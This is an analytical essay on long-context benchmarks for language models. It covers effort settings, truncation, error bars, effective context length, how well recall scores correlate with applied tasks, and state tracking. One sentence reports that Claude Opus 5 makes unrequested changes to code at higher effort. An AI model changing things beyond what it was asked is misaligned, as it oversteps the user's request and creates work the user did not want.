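### Does more reasoning help?

Most recent models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the user can often set the level of effort. In MRCR, a model could use the reasoning to list the poems about tapirs in order and then copy the right one. Without it, the model has to choose a poem before writing its first word. In Graphwalks, it could write down the nodes it has reached after each step. Effort should therefore matter a great deal in both tests, but there is little evidence in the published scores of how much.

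OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at the "xhigh" effort setting, but for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol it reports each model's best score at any effort. Taking the best of several runs tends to overstate a model's accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol has five effort settings, according to Anthropic. If all five were equally good and their errors independent, the best of five runs on 100 questions would be about 3 points above a true score near 90 percent. That could explain part of Sol's lead over GPT-5.5, but not the much larger gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

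A higher effort setting doesn't always give a better score. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Claude Opus 5 does best at medium effort because it makes more unrequested changes at higher settings. Recall is a different task, but the example shows why a developer might report the score from the best setting instead of the highest.

The most puzzling case is Claude Opus 4.7, whose reported score on MRCR v2 with eight needles at 256,000 tokens is well below that of the older Opus 4.6. The figure usually quoted for Opus 4.6 is 91.9 percent, while OpenAI's table lists Opus 4.7 at 59.2 percent. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's document, also describes a regression in retrieving one of many needles, alongside improvements in programming and vision. Opus 4.6 also did well in Huang and colleagues' tests, where it ranked first of 26 models over the full range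 up to a million tokens. Its overall score fell least when they extended the range from 128,000 tokens to a million.

Opus 4.7 may have scored lower because it reasoned less before answering. This is an inference, because the two scores come from different models, which may also differ in training. Running Opus 4.7 on the same questions at several effort settings would test the explanation, and a rise from 59 towards 90 with more effort would support it.

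The Graphwalks results are evidence against a general decline in how Opus 4.7 handles long texts. At 256,000 tokens it beat GPT-5.5 by about 3 points on both Graphwalks tasks, although GPT-5.5 scored 28 points higher on MRCR at a similar length. Opus 4.7's problem on MRCR seems specific to telling near-identical passages apart or to copying the chosen one.

Evidence from many models also supports the explanation about effort but is no more conclusive. Huang and colleagues counted a model as a reasoning model if its recommended setting makes it write out its reasoning. When they extended the range from 128,000 to a million tokens, 11 of the 15 reasoning models lost less than a quarter of their overall score, while the non-reasoning models lost between 19.8 and 60.5 percent. The two groups also differ in training and perhaps in context window size, and Huang and colleagues call the result a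 correlation.

The NoLiMa experiment with Llama 3.3 70B is a cleaner comparison because only the instructions changed. Reasoning step by step helped only a little, and the model had no special training in it.

### Open models on invented documents

Developers choose which scores to publish, so independent tests are a useful check. Roig tested 26 open models on questions about documents at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Some questions need a fact from one document, others need facts from several, and the rest are about things the documents don't mention. The median model lost 10.4 points of overall accuracy between the two lengths. Only the very small Llama 3.2 1B improved, and it answered fewer than 30 percent of the questions correctly at either length.

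The ten models with the best scores at 128,000 tokens lost between 3 and 11 points, while Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, lost 26 to 28. The median loss therefore overstates the decline for the better open models of 2025.

Eleven models could also take in 200,000 tokens. The next table gives four of them.

| Model | Correct, 32K (percent) | 128K | 200K | Made-up answers, 32K (percent) | 128K | 200K |
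|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91.2 | 80.0 | 71.7 | 12.2 | 16.9 | 27.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5 | 63.9 | 61.6 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 37.7 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 71.6 |

GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next score almost the same at 32,000 tokens and differ by only 2 points at 128,000. At 200,000, GLM 4.6's score drops sharply, and it makes up answers to most questions about things that the documents don't contain. Its score at 128,000 didn't predict this failure, which may occur only near the limit of its context window, about 200,000 tokens.

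Made-up answers became more frequent in 19 of the 26 models between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but the median increase was only 2.7 points. Questions without an answer are also only part of the test, so for a typical model most of the overall loss must come from questions that the documents do answer. Roig, however, attributes much of the loss to made-up answers.

Accuracy falls most on questions that need several documents. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 92.9 to 81.7 percent on questions about a single document and from 93.1 to 60.7 percent on questions about several. As in Graphwalks, the task can grow with the text, because longer texts contain more documents and a question such as how many contracts a company signed may involve more items to find and count.

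Roig also found that at long lengths, some models start repeating themselves and never finish their answer, a failure unrelated to finding facts. This happens most often at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token. At 32,000 tokens, the effect is negligible for most models. LV-Eval also chooses tokens this way, so a model tested on it today could lose points in long texts by repeating itself. Roig's comparisons between lengths reduce this problem by using each model's best temperature at each length.

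### Which abilities fade after 128,000 tokens?

ATLAS tests eight abilities, including retrieval, reasoning over graphs, programming and learning from examples in the text. For seven of them, Huang and colleagues measured scores at up to eight lengths, from 8,000 to a million tokens, and averaged the scores over that range. The average weights each stretch between two lengths by its size in tokens, so the stretch from 8,000 to 128,000 gets only 12 percent of the weight, and the one from 512,000 to a million gets half.

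They define decay as the fraction by which the average score falls when the range extends to a million tokens instead of ending at 128,000. The last column below shows the average score between 128,000 and a million tokens, calculated by removing the shorter texts from the full average.

| Model and task | Average, 8K–128K | Average, 8K–1M | Decay (percent) | Calculated average, 128K–1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
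| GPT-5.2, retrieval | 88.2 | 47.3 | 46 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, retrieval | 85.0 | 49.7 | 42 | 45 |
| GPT-5.2, question answering | 74.9 | 30.5 | 59 | 25 |

As the context grows, accuracy falls most on retrieval and question answering, where several models lose more than 40 percent. In many models it falls less on programming, and it can stay almost constant on learning from examples. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both average about 98 percent on learning from examples over the full range of lengths.

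The retrieval test is MRCR with eight needles. The question-answering test gives the model a large collection of passages and asks it to name the ones relevant to a question, with no credit unless it names every required passage. Since this is also a retrieval task, the two results are better understood as one finding, that models get worse at picking the right passages out of a large collection. Huang and colleagues also made some of the shorter texts by removing passages from the longest ones, so a longer text contains more competing passages as well as more tokens.

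Truncation affects some of the results, because Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any text that exceeds a model's window, as Yuan and colleagues did for LV-Eval. If GPT-5.2's window holds 256,000 tokens, the model receives half of a 512,000-token text and a quarter of a million-token one. If it would otherwise score 88 at every length, and its score drops in proportion to the share of the text it receives, its retrieval average over the full range would be about 55.

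The cut does more damage on MRCR because it also changes the numbering of what remains. With eight tapir poems spread evenly through a 512,000-token conversation, only the first two and the last two survive, and the seventh now looks like the third. Only the first two can still be identified by number. If the model gets credit for those alone, its average over the full range drops to about 44. The actual figure, 47.3, lies between the two estimates, so missing text could explain most or all of GPT-5.2's decline in retrieval.

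A limited context window can't explain the drop in Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, which is almost as large even though the model accepts a million tokens. GPT-5.4 also accepts a million tokens, and its MRCR score in OpenAI's table drops from 86.0 to 36.6 over the same lengths. Both models had the text but still picked the wrong reply or copied the right one badly.

The overall ranking also changes with the length range. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first up to 128,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first up to a million. GPT-5.5 is third in both ranges, while GPT-5.2 drops from fourth in the shorter range to eighth in the longer one.

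### The fall from 16k to 256k words today

Truncation is the main cause of the fall in accuracy for models with small context windows. It does not affect models with million-token windows, which can hold even LV-Eval's longest English text, but it would still affect many open models at 256k.

In 2026, some models still lost accuracy as texts grew longer, even when the texts fit in the context window, but the loss shrank quickly. Between the MRCR range that includes LV-Eval's 16k level and the one that includes its 256k level, GPT-5.4 lost 41 percent of its score and GPT-5.5 lost 16 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent in the longer range, so its score did not fall. Astra would probably also do well on factrecall at 256k, because factrecall has only two confusing facts, while MRCR has eight near-identical requests.

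Open models do worse at these lengths. The median model had already lost 10 points on Roig's longer texts of 128,000 tokens. That is about 96,000 English words, between LV-Eval's 64k and 128k levels. The losses are largest when an answer depends on several documents, as in LV-Eval's multi-hop datasets.

MRCR also doesn't test whether a model can find a fact when the question is worded differently from the text. A request for the second poem about tapirs repeats the words of the original request, so the model can find all eight candidates by matching words and then only has to count. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score therefore doesn't show that it could answer differently worded questions at that length. NoLiMa does test this, and even o1 did badly on it at 32,000 tokens.

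## How should scores at different lengths be compared?

LV-Eval's multifieldqa-en-mixup has 101 questions about English documents. The table shows three models' scores from Yuan and colleagues, with two common measures of how much the scores fall as length increases.

| multifieldqa-en-mixup | Score at 16k | Score at 256k | Points lost | Share kept (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.46 | 19.05 | 20.41 | 48 |
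| Llama3-8B-1M | 21.30 | 14.42 | 6.88 | 68 |
| Yi-6B | 10.01 | 4.69 | 5.32 | 47 |

Llama-3.1-70B has the highest score at both lengths, Llama3-8B-1M keeps the largest share of its score, and Yi-6B loses the fewest points.

Someone choosing a model for texts of a known length needs the absolute score at that length. Llama-3.1-70B loses half its score by 256k but still does better there than the other two models.

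The point drop is the score at the shorter length minus the score at the longer one. If the score is plain accuracy, the drop is how many more answers in a hundred will be wrong with the longer text. It is a poor way to compare models, because a model with a low score at the shorter length can't drop far. Yi-6B, for example, could not have dropped by more than about 10 points.

The retention ratio is the score at the longer length divided by the score at the shorter one. It makes models with different starting scores easier to compare, which helps developers find the best method of extending the context window. But it doesn't show why a score fell. At 256k, Llama-3.1-70B receives only about 38 percent of an English text, while Llama3-8B-1M receives all of it. At 64k, where the texts fit into both windows, the two models keep 82 and 88 percent of their 16k scores, so truncation probably explains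 much of the gap between them at 256k.

Retention ratios mean little when the starting score is very low. On cmrc-mixup, Yi-6B rises from 1.05 at 16k to 2.54 at 256k, a retention of 242 percent, although it gets almost nothing right at either length. Points a model can score without the text also inflate the ratio. ChatGLM3-6B keeps 39 percent of its score on hotpotwikiqa-mixup, but only 14 percent after subtracting its closed-book score of 4.96 from the scores at both lengths.

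Dividing a model's score at a longer length by its score at a shorter one can make a large change look small when both scores are near 100. Qwen2.5-72B scores 98.5 on factrecall-en at 16k and 94.0 at 64k. It keeps 95 percent of its score, but its shortfall from 100 quadruples, from 1.5 points to 6.

### Effective context length

A curve can also be reduced to a single length. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective context length as the longest text at which it still scores above a fixed threshold. The score is an average over 13 tasks, with 500 examples per task at each of six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The threshold is 85.6 percent, Llama2-7B's score at 4,000 tokens.

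The next table applies this threshold and two others to four of their models.

| Model | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length at 85.6 | At 84 | At 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 92.1 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 64K | 64K | 16K |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.6 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 32K | 64K | 16K |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 93.4 | 90.9 | 84.7 | 31.7 | 32K | 64K | 32K |
| GradientAI's Llama-3-70B | 90.8 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 | 16K | 32K | 16K |

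GradientAI's model misses the threshold at 32K by 0.2 points, which halves its effective length. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, even with 6,500 examples. Lowering the threshold from 85.6 to 84 doubles the effective length of four of the 17 models, including the last three in the table.

Effective length depends most on the choice of threshold when a model's scores decline gradually. GLM4-9B has an effective length of 16K with a threshold of 90 and at least 128K with a threshold of 83. Mixtral-8x22B's score drops sharply after 64K, so any threshold between 32 and 84 gives the same effective length.

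Effective length also depends on the task. Hsieh and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group of tasks, again using Llama2-7B's score at 4,000 tokens. Yi-34B then has an effective length of 16K for retrieval, 64K for tracing variables, 16K for counting words and more than 128K for answering questions. The last figure is so high only because the threshold for those questions is low, at 49.7 percent, and Yi-34B still scores 59.9 percent at 128K.

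On retrieval, Yi-34B scored 96.8 at 8K, just below the threshold of 96.9, and 97.3 at 16K. Its effective length is 16K even though it missed the threshold at 8K.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, recommends reporting a model's effective length with the task, metric and threshold used, and giving a range if the exact length is unknown. Qwen3-8B found all four needles in all 30 trials at every length up to 28,000 tokens. When it had to follow a variable through six steps, it was right in all 30 trials at 2,000 tokens but in only 9 of 30 at 16,000. With a threshold of 85 percent, its effective length for this task is between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens.

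Qwen3-14B made no errors on the same task up to 28,000 tokens, so Verma reports its effective length as "at least 28k". But thirty trials is a small sample, and a model that is right 90 percent of the time would get all 30 right in about one of every 24 sets of 30.

### Comparing a score with short-text ability

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, argue that average scores on long texts mostly reflect how good a model is at the task in general. They propose LongScore, which compares the score at length *l* with the model's score on short texts:

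LongScore = (S_l − B) / B, where B = (S_2k + S_4k + S_6k) / 3.

The base ability, B, is a model's average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. The retention ratio is the model's score at a longer length divided by B, and LongScore is that ratio minus 1. A LongScore of −30 percent means that the model's score at the longer length is 70 percent of B.

They also applied the formula to RULER results, with the score at 4,000 tokens as the base.

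| RULER | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Average, 8K–128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, score | 96.5 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 88.2 |
| Yi-34B, score | 93.3 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LongScore (percent) | – | −0.7 | −1.1 | −1.7 | −8.3 | −30.9 | −8.6 |
| Yi-34B, LongScore (percent) | – | −1.1 | −2.1 | −6.2 | −10.8 | −17.1 | −7.5 |

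Llama-3.1-70B has the higher average score, but Yi-34B has the better average LongScore. Yang, Jin and colleagues consider the LongScore ranking a correction of the first.

However, the swap comes entirely from the results at 128K. Llama-3.1-70B has the better LongScore at every other length, and without 128K its average would be −3.0 percent against −5.1 for Yi-34B. The plain scores show that Yi-34B is better at 128K and Llama-3.1-70B is better up to 64K, which is more useful than either average. Llama-3.1-70B's score at 128K is also odd, because the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scores 77.0 there, ten points higher.

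LongScore shows how strongly base ability can affect an average. On 100-LongBench, four open models ranked in the same order by average score as by base ability, with Qwen2.5-14B first and Llama-3.1-8B third. By LongScore, Llama-3.1-8B ranked first at −17.4 percent and Qwen2.5-14B last at −31.1 percent. Context windows may explain part of this difference, since the researchers had to extend Qwen2.5-14B's original window of 32,000 tokens.

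Yang, Jin and colleagues warn that LongScore fluctuates when a model's base ability is weak. With their 100 samples per length, chance typically moves LongScore by about 5 percentage points for a model that answers 90 percent of questions correctly on both short and long texts, and by about 17 points for one that answers 40 percent correctly. Noise of this size may help explain why Llama-3.1-8B's LongScore for questions about several documents was −30 percent at 8K and +20 percent at 128K.

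### Two hundred positions, one question

The standard error of a score estimates how far chance typically moves it from the score that an unlimited number of similar trials would give. For *n* independent answers that are either right or wrong, with a share *p* right, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

A factrecall score of 50 percent, based on 200 trials, has a standard error of √(0.25 / 200), or about 3.5 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 43 to 57 percent.

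This calculation covers only the chance variation between trials with the same question, not how much the score would change if Yuan and colleagues had written a different question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of error. Running more trials with the same question reduces only the first.

One of Miller's examples makes the difference concrete. Suppose some questions are harder than others, so that a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between repeated answers to one question is 1/6. With *q* questions and *k* trials of each, the standard error is

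√((1/12 + 1/(6k)) / q).

| 200 trials made up of | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 200 questions, one trial each | 3.5 |
| 20 questions, ten trials each | 7.1 |
| 1 question, 200 trials | 29.0 |

If the aim is to measure recall in general, the error of a factrecall score could be eight times as large as the usual formula suggests. The true figure depends on how much accuracy varies between questions, which can't be estimated from the single question factrecall uses. Writing 20 needles and placing each at ten depths would be far more informative and need no more trials.

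Related questions cause a milder form of the same problem. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller treated the questions about each passage as a group, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

Running the test again doesn't reveal this error either. *CoRA-Bench* (2026) gave a model the same 500 BABILong questions, with their full texts, three times. The scores apparently ranged from 30.8 to 31.6 percent, but the 95 percent interval, which also allows for the choice of questions, is 27.3 to 35.1 percent. For NoLiMa, *CoRA-Bench* groups related needles when it estimates the error.

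Llama-3.1-70B's scores show how much a single question can matter. At 16k, the model scores 85.2 on factrecall-en and 17.0 on factrecall-zh. The formula gives each score a standard error of less than 3 points, so needle placement can't explain the 68-point gap. A reader might conclude that the model is far worse at finding facts in Chinese.

On multifieldqa, however, it scores 39.46 in English and 39.16 in Chinese at the same length, on separate sets of 101 and 133 questions. ChatGLM3-6B scores 0 on factrecall-zh but does better in Chinese than in English on multifieldqa, 32.4 against 25.4. The gaps between languages on factrecall must come largely from the particular needle, confusing facts and surrounding book used in each.

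The two factrecall questions also distort the averages for each language. At 16k, Llama-3.1-70B's English average is 15.6 points above its Chinese average. Without factrecall, the averages are 36.8 and 32.2, so the two questions account for 11 of those points.

### Comparing the same questions at two lengths

LV-Eval uses the same questions at every length. If each length had its own questions, a score could fall because the questions for the longer texts were harder. Shared questions also allow a tester to check which answers changed between lengths.

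Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 16k and again at 256k, with these invented results.

| | Right at 256k | Wrong at 256k |
|---|---|---|
| Right at 16k | 45 | 20 |
| Wrong at 16k | 8 | 27 |

The model scores 65 percent at 16k and 53 percent at 256k, a drop of 12 points. If the two lengths had used different questions, the standard error of the drop would be

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 100 + 0.53 × 0.47 / 100) = 6.9 points.

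The 95 percent interval would run from −1.5 to 25.5 points, so there might be no real drop.

A paired comparison uses the difference for each question. It is 1 for the 20 questions that the model got right only at 16k, −1 for the 8 it got right only at 256k, and 0 for the other 72. The standard error of the average difference is

√((0.28 − 0.12²) / 99) = 5.2 points.

The interval now runs from 1.8 to 22.2 points, which excludes zero. A simpler test uses only the 28 answers that changed. If length made no difference, each answer would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur only 3.6 percent of the time.

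Pairing helps because a question that is hard at one length is usually hard at the other too. It doesn't remove other differences between the texts, such as the depth of the evidence, and factrecall still has only one question. Pairing also requires the score for every question, not just the averages. The same method works for partial scores such as F1, using the difference in score on each question. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates such calculations.

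Testing every pair of lengths raises the chance of a false positive. LV-Eval has five lengths and therefore ten pairs. If the tests were independent and length had no effect, there would be a 40 percent chance of at least one result below the usual 5 percent limit. A simple correction divides the limit by ten, to 0.5 percent, so the invented result of 3.6 percent would no longer count as significant. No correction is needed if the tester decides in advance to compare only 16k with 256k. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends combining paired questions with such a correction when ranking several models.

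### What a report should state

A graph of scores against length needs to state the unit of length. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* measures texts in characters because token counts depend on the model. A text therefore has the same length on every model's curve, but readers also need token counts to tell whether the text fits in a model's context window.

Anyone comparing scores also needs to know what the tester did with texts that were too long for the model's window. In Hsieh and colleagues' version of Kamradt's test, LongChat-7B drops from 98.4 percent at 32K, the size of its window, to zero at 64K. With the truncation Yuan and colleagues use, it could have scored close to 50 percent. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) truncates RULER texts for models with small windows.

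Comparing the score at each length with the closed-book score shows how much of the model's accuracy depends on reading the text. On BABILong, *CoRA-Bench* reports 31.1 percent with the full text and 15.0 percent with no text, so nearly half the score doesn't require the text.

Comparing scores at different lengths requires a score on short texts, because much of the fall in accuracy can happen below the shortest length a benchmark tests. LV-Eval's shortest level is 16k. In NoLiMa, Llama 3.3 70B's score at 32,000 tokens was 72 percent of its score at 16,000 tokens, but only 44 percent of its short-text score.

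A report should give the number of distinct questions next to the number of trials. When questions are related, Miller recommends reporting the number of groups as well. For factrecall-en, the entry would be 200 trials and one question at each length.

The report should also give the reasoning budget, including the limit on output length. Verma raised this limit from 8 to 1,024 tokens on a school mathematics test, and Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.08 to 93.18 percent. In a separate run with reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all 256 on reasoning, never reached an answer field and scored 8.4 percent.

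The budget can also change how fast scores fall as texts get longer. In *CL-bench*, more models benefited substantially from higher reasoning effort when the texts were long, so a model's scores may fall faster at a low setting than at a high one. If a model needs more reasoning to answer questions about longer texts, a fixed output limit will also cut off more of its answers as the texts grow. Reporting the share of cut-off answers at each length would make these losses visible.

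## Do recall scores predict work on real documents?

Someone who wants a model to review contracts or change a large program cares about recall scores only if they predict how well the model will do that work. The scores are valid predictors only if, among the models a user would seriously consider, those with higher scores also do better on applied tasks. Applied performance should also fall at the same lengths as recall.

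The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n the number of models, then, without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on recall and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on summaries. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Two of the ten pairs of models are in the opposite order, so even at 0.8, a user who chooses between two models by recall will sometimes pick the one that is worse at summaries.

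### Correlations among the models of 2024

In HELMET, Yen and colleagues calculated this measure for 35 models at 128,000 tokens, comparing recall tests with five kinds of applied task. These tasks include re-ranking, in which the model ranks passages by relevance, and learning from examples, in which it assigns new questions to categories after seeing many labelled ones.

| Rank correlation with | Document questions | Summaries | Re-ranking | Answers with citations | Learning from examples | Average |
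|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain needle test | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Needle among similar needles | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Set of four recall tasks | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Questions over Wikipedia passages | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Recall scores clearly correlate with scores on applied tasks, though most weakly with learning from examples. It is less certain that some recall tests predict applied work better than others, because with 35 models a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. Yen and colleagues also chose the four recall tasks partly because they correlated well with applied tasks, which inflates the correlations in the third row.

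The correlations also depend on including models that are bad at everything. HELMET gives detailed scores for 22 models with windows of at least 128,000 tokens. The correlation between the recall set and document questions, calculated from those scores, is 0.55 for all 22 models but only 0.19 for the 12 with a recall score of at least 85. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowers both figures because it combines high recall with the lowest score on document questions. Without it, they are 0.71 and 0.35. Either way, recall scores are much less useful for ranking good models than for separating them from bad ones.

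| Score at 128,000 tokens | Recall set | Document questions | Re-ranking | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.9 | 59.3 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| ProLong-8B | 98.8 | 43.9 | 22.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0 | 59.6 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 82.4 | 62.0 | 47.7 | 40.4 |

Llama-3.1-8B has a higher recall score than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Gemini scores about fifteen times as high on answers with citations. The May version of GPT-4o has the lowest recall in the table but the best score on document questions.

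Recall scores are no better at predicting how length affects other tasks. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, the August version of GPT-4o stayed at about 100 on recall, but its score fell from 86.9 to 50.0 on re-ranking, where longer inputs contain more passages to sort, and rose from 41.8 to 59.3 on document questions. The document score probably rose because documents are cut to the required length, so a longer input includes more of the book or script that the question is about.

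### Newer models

The closest thing to a repetition on newer models is *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author. *LEAPS* tested 30 models on recall and on two abilities that recall tests leave out, state tracking and pattern learning. State tracking means working out how things stand after a series of changes. An example of pattern learning is predicting a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games. The text doesn't contain the answer in either case.

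At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other commercial models came close to full marks on recall, but many did no better than a simple guess on three state-tracking tasks. One of these tasks describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and a long series of swaps. The model must give the final positions of the balls on one table.

*LEAPS* reports correlations only among its own tasks, but its tables allow a comparison with recall. For the 25 open models at 64,000 tokens, the rank correlation between recall and state tracking is 0.52. Among the 17 models with recall above 95 percent, the correlation is 0.40, which could be due to chance with so few models. GPT-OSS-120B ranks nineteenth on recall but first on state tracking.

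This is weaker evidence about applied work than HELMET's. Half of the state-tracking tasks are artificial games or markets, and the researchers told the models not to solve them with code. Several open models also used up their 16,000 reasoning tokens by going through the swaps one at a time, so their lost points don't necessarily mean they lost track of the swaps.

### The dispute over MRCR

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored far lower than Opus 4.6 on MRCR, the test with near-identical requests. Boris Cherny of Anthropic responded on X that the company had kept MRCR in the model's system card for scientific honesty but was slowly phasing it out. He objected that the test stacks up distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long contexts. He wrote that Anthropic cared more about applied ability than about finding needles, and considered Graphwalks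 a better measure of that ability. He added that the new model had done very well on long code in the company's internal use.

Anthropic probably didn't invent the objection to excuse this one score, though a developer has a motive to play down a test on which its new model does badly. The company had already left MRCR out of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and Cherny said the reasons were the same.

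Some users' experience fits Cherny's account. *Opus 4.7 Part 2* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects reactions to the release. One programmer reported that they could now work with 400,000 to 500,000 tokens of context without the model going badly wrong. Another user said Opus 4.7 was the first model to consistently understand their unpublished story, which is full of characters who lie to each other. But the story was only 160 kilobytes long, perhaps 40,000 tokens, and such reports come from people who chose to post them. Mowshowitz also understood that Opus 4.6 had reached its high MRCR score with a very large reasoning budget that Opus 4.7 doesn't support. If so, the drop in score reflects a change in how long the model reasons, which could matter in some applied work but not all.

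The main reply to Cherny is that real material is full of near-duplicates. A contract goes through several drafts, a server logs almost the same line every minute, an email thread quotes the same message many times, and programmers write successive versions of the same function. *LEAPS* includes a task built from such material. The model reads files from a real software project, followed by the changes that programmers made to them in 2026. It must then reproduce three to five lines as they stand after all the changes, so earlier versions of those lines act as distractors. The average score over all models and lengths up to 128,000 tokens is 30 percent.

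*CorporateBench* (Labutov, 2026) simulates the documents of four companies, the largest with 10,000 employees. Five models did worse as the collection approached a realistic size. Both results show that realistic material is hard, but not how much of the difficulty comes from near-duplicates rather than from length or the need to apply changes.

HELMET provides more direct evidence that adding distractors makes a needle test a better predictor of one applied task, answering questions about novels, at least for the models of 2024. Scores on the plain test had a correlation of 0.63 with scores on that task, compared with 0.81 when the text also contained similar needles. Part of the reason is that most models scored either perfectly or close to zero on the plain test, so it could barely rank them.

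Graphwalks also doesn't seem closer to everyday use, since hardly anyone needs to read a long list of links between nodes. Yen, Mani and colleagues classify both Graphwalks and MRCR as recall tests. At 128,000 tokens, eight of the open models they tested scored above zero on MRCR, and those eight rank in a similar order on both tests, with a correlation of 0.76.

Cherny is right that a developer should care more about applied ability, but his argument doesn't show that Graphwalks measures it better. Showing that would require correlating scores on each test with scores on applied tasks, using current models. The leaderboard by Mai and Attia could provide some of this evidence, since it includes MRCR as well as tasks that involve answering questions about novels and summarizing them. Anthropic has since moved on from Graphwalks too, and now uses ProgramBench, a programming test.

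### Facts that change

In most recall tests, a fact stays true once it appears, but many real documents contain facts that later change. *StateBench* (2026), an announcement from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the example of a mystery novel in which John gives Mary the knife just before a murder. A reader who remembers only that John had the knife will suspect the wrong person.

StateBench, a benchmark from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026), separates four kinds of change. It uses variables and numbers, but the village minutes from earlier can illustrate the same distinctions.

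| Kind of change | Example | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| None | Marta Oduya founded the choir. | One sentence |
| Replacement | The clerk's office is now in the school. | The latest sentence about the office |
| Change relative to the old value | The roof fund rises by 40 pounds. | The starting sum and every later change |
| Swap | The church and the school exchange caretakers. | Every swap that affects the answer, in order |

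A single-fact recall test covers only the first row. A model can also handle the second row by searching, if it picks the most recent match. Searching may not work for the last two rows, because the document may never state the current sum or the current caretaker. One missed change can make the answer wrong. A model that handles each change correctly 99.9 percent of the time would handle 1,000 changes without a mistake only 37 percent of the time.

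Petty and colleagues made the four kinds comparable by deriving them from the same sequences, with the same number of variables and changes at the same positions. They tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four models did well on fixed and replaced values. On the other two kinds, their accuracy fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, a small fraction of current models' context windows.

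Random sequences of additions and swaps are no more natural than random strings, so Petty and colleagues checked whether ordinary code has similar properties. For short Python functions, they counted the steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result. Many functions had very few of these steps, but many others had a high share, like the two hard kinds of sequence. So some real code requires this ability, though the functions are far shorter than the benchmark's longest sequences.

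The wording of a test also affects scores. Petty and colleagues wrote each sequence in six formats and found that open models did much better when it looked like a task from RULER, the older recall benchmark, than when it described edits to a spreadsheet. With fixed values, small models were nearly perfect in the RULER format and close to guessing in the spreadsheet format. A RULER score could therefore badly mislead someone who works with spreadsheets.

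Finding the right passages may not be enough even in ordinary conversations. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) studies systems that store facts from earlier sessions and finds that they make errors about facts that have changed, even when retrieval is perfect. The paper's own method did better, mainly because it marked outdated facts as replaced and prompted the model to work out the current state again.

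### Whole novels, read or searched

A model can use code to help it track changes or find facts. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes a short program that picked out the swapped pair in each line of a document and carried out the swaps. It solved all 15 documents, taking a median of 0.26 milliseconds for 1,000 swaps. The program works only if every line has the same format, but an agent that can write such a program doesn't need to keep the whole sequence in its context window.

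Searching can replace recall in a similar way. In *SagaScale*, Du and colleagues compared three ways of answering 1,124 questions about 103 novels, half of them longer than 228,000 tokens. In the first, the model receives the whole book. In the second, a search program gives it the three 512-token passages that most resemble the question. In the third, the model acts as an agent and writes up to eight search queries of its own, receiving three passages each time. The agent therefore receives at most about 12,000 tokens, roughly 5 percent of a typical book.

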